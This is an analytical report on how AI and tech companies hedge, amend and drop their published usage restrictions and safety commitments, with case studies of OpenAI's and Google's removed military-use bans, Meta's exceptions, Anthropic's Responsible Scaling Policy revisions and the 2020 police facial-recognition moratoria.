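# Hedges and revision clauses in AI companies' usage restrictions and safety commitments

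## What companies publish, who can change it, and the kinds of hedge

Companies that develop AI models publish rules for what customers may do with the models, and promises about how the companies will handle models that become dangerous, such as models that can help someone build a biological weapon. The companies wrote most of these texts voluntarily and can usually rewrite their own. Other people still rely on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes the companies' safety policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

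A change that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made to its rules for customers shows the difficulty.

| OpenAI's rule until 10 January 2024 | OpenAI's rule afterwards |
|---|---|
| No "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No use of the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |

Both columns mention weapons, but only the left one mentions "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion; The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed it. In the change log of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for that day mentions only an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national-security work and that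 the new wording gave it "the ability to have these discussions". Under the version in force since November 2026, less than three years after the deletion, customers may not use OpenAI's models for national security "without our review and approval".

A reader in 2023 would have found no warning in the old line that it might change. Many other pledges include one, with words such as "currently" or "living document". These are hedges, which are any wording that lets a pledge's author later do less than the pledge seems to promise. How far an outsider can rely on a pledge depends partly on its hedges and partly on the kind of text it appears in. This section starts with the kind of text because that determines who can change the pledge.

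### Five kinds of text

A usage policy sets the rules for what customers may do with a company's models. Only the company can change it, and it binds the customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, "applies to anyone who submits inputs" to its products. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may" warn the customer or cut off access, but it doesn't have to do either. So when a company is reported to have banned a use, it has told customers not to use its models that way and has at most implied that it will enforce the rule. These policies also change often. OpenAI logged fourteen changes to its own between February 2021 and October 2026, about one every five months.

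In a statement of principles, a company tells the public what it will and will not build. Only the company can change the statement, which binds the company mostly through its reputation. Google published such a statement in 2018 and called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google did not name any person or body that would have to approve a change.

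A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. It binds the company's managers and staff, and the company can change it, usually by a procedure set out in the framework. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group reviews changes, and the chief executive or their delegate decides whether to approve them.

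Joint pledges with governments are promises that several companies make in the same words. The shared text binds each signatory politically and none can rewrite it alone, but a signatory can stop honouring a pledge that is voluntary. OpenAI (2023) described the first version of its Preparedness Framework as one way of meeting the "voluntary commitments to safety, security and trust" that it had made in July 2023, when the White House collected such promises from leading AI companies. OpenAI can rewrite this framework even though it cannot change the joint text.

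A customer contract binds both parties, and ordinarily neither can change it alone. One example is OpenAI's agreement to supply the US Department of War, the government's current name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI announced the agreement on 28 February 2026, and two days later the parties added a clause against surveillance of Americans, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms.

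Most customers instead sign terms that require them to follow a usage policy the company can rewrite. Under Anthropic's (2024) standard terms for customers who use Claude through Google's Vertex cloud platform, the customer accepts the usage policy as part of the contract and agrees that it "may be updated by Anthropic". OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) likewise incorporate its usage policies, along with any other policies that OpenAI may provide in writing.

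### Amendment, waiver, breach and lapse

A pledge can stop working in four ways. The company can amend the pledge's text, waive it for one case, or breach it while it is in force. The pledge can also lapse under its own terms.

Amendments are the easiest to find. In a prominent case in February 2025, Google removed its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that replaced the old principles with three new tenets, does not mention the list. Companies also amend less famous rules. Anthropic once prohibited all lobbying and campaign content but later revisited the ban, and its current policy focuses on deception and voter suppression.

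Waivers are harder to see. OpenAI may exempt a particular partner from certain rules, but only for the use and under the conditions it has approved. Its policy does not commit it to publishing these waivers, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy how many it has granted.

A commitment can lapse without anyone changing the text. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The duty ends once Anthropic stops believing it has that lead.

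Outsiders learn of breaches mainly when a company reports them. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations, the tests for dangerous capabilities, three days after the three-month interval ended. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged the risk from these shortfalls minimal. The version of the policy that took effect on 15 October 2024 extended the interval to six months.

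The late evaluation also shows why a company that amends a rule first never breaches it. Conduct is a breach only if it violates a rule in force at the time. If Anthropic had adopted the six-month interval a week before the three months ran out, the same tests, finished on the same day, would have been done well before the deadline. Under the current RSP, Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so if the board agrees, the company can change a rule on the day it would otherwise break it.

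A count of breaches therefore favours companies that edit their pledges promptly and counts against those that admit small failures. A better measure is durability, meaning the time from a pledge's publication until someone first breaches it or weakens it by amendment.

A company that amends its policy first opens itself to some scrutiny, because the change leaves a public date and two texts to compare. The amount depends on how well the company records its changes. Anthropic keeps a dated list of RSP versions and links marked-up comparisons for several of them, but not for version 3.0, the most thorough rewrite. OpenAI's log entry for 10 January 2024 did not mention the military.

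### Six kinds of hedge

A temporal hedge ties a pledge to the present, to a fixed term or to an event. "We currently focus this work on three areas of frontier capability", OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework. Sixteen months earlier there had been four areas, one of them persuasion, which OpenAI has since moved out of the framework. Not every "today" is a hedge, though. OpenAI explains that its Department of War contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that a later loosening of the law would not loosen the contract. There the word is meant to hold the standard in place. (How well it does so is open to question: in the clauses OpenAI has published, only one Pentagon directive carries a date that fixes the version.)

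A revision clause is a statement in the text that the text itself may change. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their safety frameworks a "living document", and Google accompanied its 2018 principles with "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A temporal hedge also allows for later change, but it lets the company act differently without editing the text, whereas under a revision clause the company would have to edit the text first.

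On a web page that the company controls, a revision clause only gives notice that the page may change, because the company could change it anyway. In a contract, the same words give the company a power it would otherwise lack. Without the phrase "may be updated by Anthropic", Anthropic would ordinarily need the customer's agreement to impose a new usage policy.

A competitor clause loosens or tightens a pledge depending on what rival developers do. If a rival releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. Anthropic's clause tightens its pledge instead. If all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

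Companies also mention rivals to explain themselves, and these explanations can be mistaken for competitor clauses. A sentence is a competitor clause if a change in rivals' conduct would change the company's duty, and a reason if it would change only the company's argument. Google wrote in 2025 of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", but none of its stated duties depend on that competition. Both kinds of sentence occur in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). Version 2.2 (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whereas the 2026 rewrite explains at length why one company's restraint may not help if others press on, and then adds duties that depend on what the others do.

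A deferred standard is a requirement whose content the company will write later, often when a capability is near. For models that reach "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels, OpenAI commits to halting further development "Until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. This is a deferred standard because the halt ends when OpenAI itself writes the specification. A temporal hedge, which "until" might suggest, would end on a date or with an event in the world.

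OpenAI's framework requires work to stop in the meantime, which makes its deferred standard a good deal stronger than one that lets work continue. On a literal reading, however, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. After that, protection depends on a separate rule in the framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

An exception clause lets the company exempt particular customers or uses while the general rule stands. OpenAI "may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", and its first example is national security. It had already set out its general position on such customers in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026). Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission, if it judges the safeguards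 adequate. An ordinary limit on a rule's scope can look similar, but users can tell whether it applies to them without asking the company to decide. For example, Anthropic's ban on breaking into computer systems does not cover security testing on systems the user owns.

A soft verb, such as "aim", "strive" or "expect", states an intention rather than a duty. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a published list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Under this policy, Anthropic "will strive to avoid situations where we revise the goals" downward merely because it cannot reach them. A firm verb can seem just as soft when the standard attached to it is vague. OpenAI says its highly capable models "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk", but people can disagree about what "sufficiently" requires.

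The difference between the two shows when the promised thing does not happen. Anthropic could lower a goal and still truthfully say that it had striven not to. If OpenAI released a highly capable model with poor safeguards, its only defense would be to argue that the safeguards were sufficient, and outsiders with evidence could argue the point too. Firm and soft wording often appears close together. Anthropic commits to having the Roadmap, which it "will maintain", but the goals in it are "not hard commitments".

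One sentence can contain several hedges. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead depends on rivals and also lasts "until" something happens. "Competitor clause" seems the better label for such a sentence, because the rivals' position determines whether the duty applies.

### Two hard cases

OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" use contained none of the six hedges. It had no "currently" and no soft verb, and it did not depend on anything rivals did. OpenAI still had full control of the text, and removed the ban by editing a web page. It is more useful to record this control separately from the hedges. If the power to edit counted as a hedge, every usage policy would be hedged to the same degree, and nobody could ask whether wording makes any difference.

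Plain wording did not guarantee enforcement either. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, while the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies were taking a growing interest in its models. But the plain wording did make the retreat visible, because a journalist could compare the two versions and see which words had been removed. If the rule had been that OpenAI did not "currently" permit military use, the company could have begun such work without editing the rule, and outsiders would have noticed the change only if they learned of the work itself.

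The other case comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War in February 2026. The Department wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on two points, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. On the weapons, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". The word "today" is part of this reason and is not a temporal hedge on the refusal itself. Amodei wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" and attached no end date or condition.

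Amodei wrote that the two uses had never been in Anthropic's contracts with the Department and "should not be included now". Because "now" follows "never", it more naturally means that the uses should stay out this time too. But it could also limit the refusal to the present, and Anthropic could use that ambiguity later.

If AI systems became reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a promise to refuse only until then would lapse. Amodei's refusal has no such condition, so Anthropic would have to announce a reversal. It could easily defend one, because Amodei also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making the systems more reliable. Amodei's main objection to mass surveillance is that it is "incompatible with democratic values", which better models would not change. Neither refusal is hedged,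 but technical progress could remove much of the basis for the weapons refusal, so it deserves less confidence over a long period.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Company | Kind of text | Pledge or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Principles | Publishes AI principles, with a list of applications it will not pursue, weapons among them |
| 25 October 2022 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Lets developers launch applications without waiting for its approval |
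| 15 February 2023 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Merges its use-case and content rules into a single set of usage policies |
| July 2023 | OpenAI and others | Joint pledge | Make voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Safety framework | Publishes RSP 1.0, which GovAI summarises as a promise to pause if adequate safeguards are not ready |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Safety framework | Publishes the Preparedness Framework; only models at "medium" risk or below, after safeguards, may go into use |
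| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Deletes the ban on "military and warfare" use |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Safety framework | RSP 2.0 extends the interval between evaluations from three months to six |
| February 2025 | Google | Principles | Drops the list of applications it will not pursue |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Safety framework | RSP 2.1 ends the promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance |
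| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Safety framework | Version 2 contains a competitor clause and no longer covers persuasion |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Safety framework | RSP 2.2 excludes more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard must withstand |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Safety framework | RSP 3.0 separates the company's own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally |
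| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic | Public statement | Refuses the Department of War two uses of Claude |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI | Customer contract | Announces its Department of War agreement; the parties add surveillance terms on 2 March |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Safety framework | RSP 3.4, the fourth revision since February, narrows the staff who must receive unredacted risk reports |
| 8 July 2026 | OpenAI | Principles | Publishes its approach to government and national-security partnerships |
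| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | Usage policy | New version takes effect, with approval requirements for national-security and law-enforcement uses |

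## Military-use bans removed by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google each published a ban on some kinds of military AI and later removed it, OpenAI in January 2024 and Google in February 2025. Both companies had said their rules could change. Google warned readers that "this list may evolve", and OpenAI put a revision clause on the same page as its ban, though not in the line that stated it. The two cases therefore don't allow a comparison between a hedged ban and an unhedged one. OpenAI's ban apparently lasted less than a year and Google's more than six years. Between the two removals, Meta, the owner of Facebook, kept its own ban but made an exception to it.

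### When OpenAI's ban began

OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" was a single bullet point under a heading about physical harm. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reprinted the passage in an appendix the same month OpenAI deleted it. The policy also banned "High risk government decision-making", including law enforcement and migration, so an intelligence agency using ChatGPT in 2023 would have broken two rules.

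The date OpenAI first added the words "military and warfare" is harder to establish. The earliest dated record of them is from 8 May 2023, in The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). The most likely starting date is 15 February 2023, when OpenAI merged its rules into one policy and logged "more specific guidance" on what it disallowed in high-risk industries. A copy of that day's policy on another website has the heading about physical harm but not the words "military and warfare". However, the copy has no sub-items under any heading, so whoever made it may have lost them. OpenAI logged no further change until January 2024, so either the words were there from February or OpenAI added them by May without logging it.

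Based on those dates, the ban lasted between 247 and 329 days, or roughly eight to eleven months. It would have lasted longer if an earlier version of the rules also barred military use, but the log's earlier entries contain no mention of such a ban.

The February copy also contains the revision clause, in which OpenAI wrote that its policies "may change as we learn more about use and abuse of our models". The clause directly follows two sentences about enforcement that The Intercept quoted from the live page in May, so it was probably still on the page then, alongside the military ban. Attentive readers therefore had a warning, but it covered the whole page, so they could not have known which rule OpenAI would remove.

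It is doubtful that the ban did much to restrain anyone while it was in force. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected his field to draw on "some of that ChatGPT sort of stuff". When The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in that case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to say more. That October, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and a reseller of its tools, presented those tools at a Pentagon training seminar. It suggested uses from document analysis to machine maintenance, according to Progressive Hub's *Microsoft pitched OpenAI to the Pentagon as a battlefield tool*, a repost of an Intercept article. These episodes show that military demand existed well before OpenAI changed the text,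 but they don't prove a breach, because neither a conference remark nor a sales pitch is a use of the model.

### What replaced it, and why

OpenAI's rule of 10 January 2024 prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others". *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints the rule's full list of examples: promoting suicide or self-harm, developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property, and breaking into systems. OpenAI had replaced a ban on all military use with a ban on certain acts, so an army that used ChatGPT for procurement paperwork would have violated the old rule but not the new one.

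OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to tell The Intercept whether the new rule covered all military use, but said that any use for the listed acts, "including by the military", was disallowed. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as nobody asked it to develop a weapon. OpenAI also narrowed its rule on government decisions. The later wording barred customers from using the models for "automated decisions" in areas such as law enforcement and migration, which leaves room for using a model to advise an official.

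OpenAI gave two explanations. In its change log and in Felix's first email, it cited readability, saying it wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply". Later, it cited work it wanted to do. It was developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect open-source software. In the fuller statement that Verdict published, a spokesperson added that it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the word "military".

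The second explanation is more informative to an outsider. Within a week of the change, OpenAI said it was "already" doing the DARPA work, so that work had almost certainly begun while the ban was in force. The ban did pose a real difficulty, because a literal reader could have called the work military even though securing open-source software is far from warfare. But OpenAI could have solved this by adding one sentence that permitted defensive cybersecurity. It deleted the whole line instead, which suggests that it wanted more freedom than the DARPA project required.

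Other outlets followed The Intercept's report of the deletion, including Engadget in *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, but the change could easily have passed unnoticed. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in online companies' terms, published a memo on the rewrite that does not mention the military. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) described the new universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples. Even when a ban is plainly worded, its removal is visible only to someone who looks for the missing words, and a general rewrite makes their absence harder to notice.

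### OpenAI's policy and defence work after the deletion

Within a week of OpenAI deleting its ban on military use, reporters had learned that it was working on software for the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024), published that October. A week after the Fortune article, OpenAI (2024) set out its position in a post on national security. It named the DARPA project, administrative work for the US Agency for International Development and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It suggested logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as future uses. Its product policy and national security teams would vet each proposed use.

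The usage policy did not yet include that vetting process. OpenAI revised the policy on 29 January 2025, but, according to its own log, only "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". In June 2025 Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of federal partnerships, said she was working on four projects, for the national laboratories, the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry (The Washington Times, 2025). The same month, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

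OpenAI's next revision, which took effect on 29 October 2025, banned "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" and use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". On paper, this tightened the policy. The 2024 harm rule had not required a defence ministry to get approval before using ChatGPT for paperwork, but the new rule did, and it let OpenAI decide which customers to approve. Over about two and a half years, the company had gone from forbidding military use, to forbidding only certain acts by any user, to allowing national-security use with its permission.

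In its log, OpenAI explained the October revision as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services" and did not mention national security. Its entry on the 2024 deletion was just as bland. OpenAI wrote the same kind of entry whether it was tightening or loosening a rule, which suggests a habit of uninformative drafting more than an effort to hide retreats in particular. Either way, outsiders learn little from the entries.

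OpenAI did give more notice of later policy changes. Customers could read the policy of 29 October almost four weeks early, since one copy was printed on 3 October. OpenAI posted the log entry for the 20 November 2026 version thirty days ahead and included the approval requirements for national security and law enforcement. Its help page *We're updating our Usage Policies* also lists these requirements.

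The 2026 text also refers customers to a separate set of principles for national-security partnerships, which show how far the company has moved since 2023. In them, OpenAI says it does not "categorically exclude" offensive military operations. It will consider systems that help select targets, but under heightened scrutiny and only if humans exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force. It still refuses to support mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI bases its refusals on "our current understanding" of the technology, a temporal hedge, and promises to communicate changes to the principles "directly", without saying to whom. By then it had signed its 2026 agreement with the Department of War. In September, The Intercept (2026) was pressing the Department for the final text of an OpenAI contract. The government had released a version containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates" and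 then disowned it.

### Google's four applications

Google's ban began with a staff protest over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding "a clear policy" against building warfare technology, according to a 2025 report by KION, a Californian television station. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (2018), a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract, and Google published its AI principles the same week in June.

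Google wrote that it would "not design or deploy AI" in four areas:

1. Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
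4. Technologies whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google's promise was much narrower than OpenAI's. In the same post, Google said it would continue to work with militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Its promise would have allowed the DARPA project that was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ban. The first item on Google's list is a cost-benefit test that Google applied to itself, and the third and fourth depend on what other people accept as norms. Only the weapons item comes close to a flat ban, but its "principal purpose" wording does not cover a general-purpose model that an army uses for targeting.

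Google acted on the list. In 2018 it dropped a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles". According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the company reviewed hundreds of AI projects in the first year. In one review, which had nothing to do with weapons, it let researchers publish a paper on imitating voices but withheld code that would have let others build voice-imitation models from arbitrary recordings. It cited "the risk of overall harm", using the language of the first item on the list.

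In 2023, The Intercept pointed out that Google was selling AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, and treated Google's AI principles as public relations. The sale alone did not violate the principles, since Google had said from the start that it would work with militaries. Whether there was a violation would depend on how the ministry used the services, and the principles gave outsiders no way to find that out.

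Google's *AI Principles*, an undated document, has the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve" directly below the list. The 2018 post has only a looser revision clause in its introduction, about "a willingness to adapt our approach", and the 2019 update repeats the four items word for word without the sentence. Google therefore probably added it between the middle of 2019 and the deletion in February 2025. The dating is loose because the 2019 text was an abridgement and a separate web page could have included the sentence earlier. If Google did add it later, the list that staff had won in 2018 was then marked as provisional. The addition didn't permit anything the list had ruled out, so it wasn't a weakening in itself.

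### The deletion of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four items from its list of excluded applications. It added a banner to the 2018 post announcing "updates to our AI Principles" and directed readers to its AI website for the current text. This was more notice than OpenAI had given, but nothing in the banner indicated that the list was gone. WIRED reported what had changed, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the US privacy group EPIC.

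One of the three tenets that replaced the old text concerns responsible development, which Google describes as a process running from design to deployment, "learning as AI advances and uses evolve" (quoted in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles, well, it has others*, an article on a telecoms news site). An outsider could check a product against the things Google said in 2018 it would not build, but it is difficult to think of a product that would plainly violate a commitment to keep learning.

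James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended Google's new approach in a blog post. They argued that AI had gone from a niche research topic to something "as pervasive as mobile phones", and wrote that they were encouraged by international work on common principles. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported that they also described a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

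Google's list covered only what Google itself would design or deploy. The spread of AI is a fairer reason to revise rules about users, since a company can't foresee what billions of people will do with a general tool. Common principles would make a company's own ban redundant only if they included the same ban, and the telecoms article reports finding no specific prohibition on weapons in the 135 pages of AI guidelines that the European Commission had just published.

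The remaining points, competition and security, seem to be the serious part of the argument. If democracies need capable AI for their defence, a leading developer does harm by refusing to help, and someone who believes this could well want the weapons item changed. But this is a poor reason for deleting the other three items. Google could have exempted the armed forces of democratic countries and kept its promises on surveillance and human rights. Manyika and Hassabis themselves named respect for human rights among the values that should guide AI.

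EPIC said Google had broken a promise with the change, and that the vague new language would let the company pursue weapons and surveillance. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told The Boston Globe (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*) that removing the harm clause was "erasing the work" of many people at the company. She expected Google to take on work the clause had ruled out.

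Google's military business did grow. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's, and in December chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for Pentagon staff. Much of the work on such a platform is office work, which Google would have accepted in 2018. These deals are therefore weak evidence for Mitchell's prediction, but without its list of banned uses, Google no longer has to show whether a contract falls under one of them.

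In July 2026, Google's developer site for China still displayed the old list in English and Chinese, including the sentence saying that the list could evolve. This is presumably an oversight, and it would be unwise to rely on the list as a pledge.

### Meta's exception

Meta banned military use of Llama, its family of models that anyone can download. In November 2024 it made an exception for US national-security users and for similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but kept the ban for everyone else.

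Making exceptions to a ban has clear advantages over deleting it. Outsiders can see who is exempt, all other armed forces remain under the ban, and Meta has to act publicly again to exempt more of them. It did so in September 2025, when it extended access to further allies, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions. But both times the exception went to customers that an American company was likely to want to serve. The armed forces still under the ban are also the ones Meta is least able to stop, because it cannot take back a model they have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can close an account. Meta's ban stopped applying to the US military three months before Google removed its list, although Meta never deleted the ban's wording.

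### What the revision clauses added

Google's list lasted about six years and eight months, seven to ten times as long as OpenAI's ban. It also had the more explicit revision clause, so these two cases don't support the idea that such a clause signals an early retreat. They are also much too different to show the opposite. Google's promise was narrower and cost it less business, and thousands of employees supported it. OpenAI's ban was one line in customer rules that the company rewrites every few months.

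OpenAI, Meta and Google probably loosened their bans more because of circumstances at the time than because of how the bans were worded. All three did so within thirteen months, although they had written their bans at different times and hedged them differently. Over the same period the US government was becoming a more eager customer, and each company that loosened its ban made it less awkward for the next to do the same. On this view, Google's list lasted longer mostly because Google had written it earlier.

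The clauses gave little useful notice, since neither specified when a change would come or which item it would affect. OpenAI did give customers helpful notice, weeks before each of its last two revisions, but this reflected a change in the company's practice, and its usage policy did not require it.

OpenAI and Google largely did not cite the revision clauses to justify removing the bans. In the statements that The Intercept published, Felix cited clarity and OpenAI's work with DARPA. Manyika and Hassabis mentioned neither Google's old list nor the sentence under it. That sentence also did not protect Google from accusations of breaking a promise. This is reasonable, because "this list may evolve" suggests that items will be added or removed with experience, and a reader would still expect there to be a list.

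Both clauses stated a ground for change, which outsiders can compare with the reasons the companies eventually gave. OpenAI's ground was learning about "use and abuse", and Google's was deepening experience. OpenAI's reason partly fits, since finding that a ban obstructs harmless security work is a way of learning about use, but it doesn't justify deleting the whole line. Google's reason fits less well, because competition between countries is not experience with AI applications. OpenAI has since made this comparison harder. It says in its policies of October 2025 and November 2026 that it updates the rules "to ensure they are not overly restrictive or to better protect our users", and almost any change, in either direction, would fit one of those grounds.

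## Pledges limited in time: police facial recognition and autonomous weapons

Nothing in the revision clauses at OpenAI and Google indicated when a ban might end. A time-limited pledge can be more informative, because it names a date or an event after which the company is free to act differently. Companies also limit pledges more loosely, by justifying them with reasons that apply only to current technology.

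### Three wordings in four days

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with a database of known faces. Activists and researchers had warned that it was less accurate for women and people of colour and that police would misuse it, as Vanian reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (2020). In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced limits on the technology within four days.

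| Company and date | Wording | What would end the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | Nothing stated |
| Amazon, 10 June | "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" | The end of the year |
| Microsoft, 11 June | No sales to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" | A federal law that fits the description |

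IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced in a letter to Congress that the company no longer sold facial recognition software. Bernoff reprints the letter in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Strictly, Krishna's sentence describes what IBM was selling at the time and does not promise that it will never sell such software again. Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development* quotes a firmer statement from later in the letter, that IBM "will not condone uses of any technology" for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

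Each company also left some uses outside its pledge. IBM would keep supporting clients who already had its facial recognition products, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. In its announcement, quoted in Input's *Amazon has placed a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it would let organisations such as Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse, keep using its Rekognition product to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Microsoft's pledge covered only US police departments.

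Amazon said it chose a year because that "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Northern California welcomed the pause but wanted a blanket ban, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. Congress did not pass the rules. On 18 May 2021, 23 days before the year was up, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler said in a news release that day that the threats from police use were "identical" to those of the year before (ACLU of Washington, 2021).

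As Wessler's remark suggests, the weakness of a fixed term is that it expires even if the reason for the pledge remains. Its advantage was that campaigners knew when Amazon would have to decide, and Amazon had to decide in public. Amazon removed that deadline when it extended the moratorium indefinitely, and it can now end the pledge at any time without breaking it.

Microsoft's "until" fitted its reason better, since the pledge would last as long as the gap in the law. But Microsoft would judge whether a law was "grounded in human rights", and it could try to influence the law. In March 2020 Washington State had adopted a facial recognition law whose main sponsor, the state senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft. If Congress passed a weak law, Microsoft could start selling facial recognition to police without breaking its pledge.

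### What the three companies did next

Microsoft wrote its ban into the terms for Azure, its cloud service, which forbid use of its facial recognition "by or for" a US police department. In May 2024, when there was still no national law, it added a similar restriction for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. By then Microsoft had kept its pledge for almost four years, and it had extended the pledge to a product that did not exist when Smith, its president, made it.

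Amazon's moratorium also lasted, but its later wording is narrower. The 2020 announcement covered "police use" of the technology, while Amazon's service terms later described a moratorium on police departments using Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations". Even in 2020 it was unclear whether "police" included federal agencies, and Amazon did not answer when reporters asked, according to Courthouse News. The question came up again in January 2024, when a Justice Department inventory of AI projects was found to list an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation. This may well be right, but it relies on the narrower wording.

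IBM's withdrawal had no time limit, yet IBM was the company that returned to large-scale face matching for a government. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, including facial recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM said that the system was not for mass surveillance and that it still did not offer "general-purpose" facial recognition. The wording of its 2020 statement gave it a defence, because a system built for one customer is arguably not general purpose, but readers who took the 2020 headlines to mean that IBM had left facial recognition would have been wrong.

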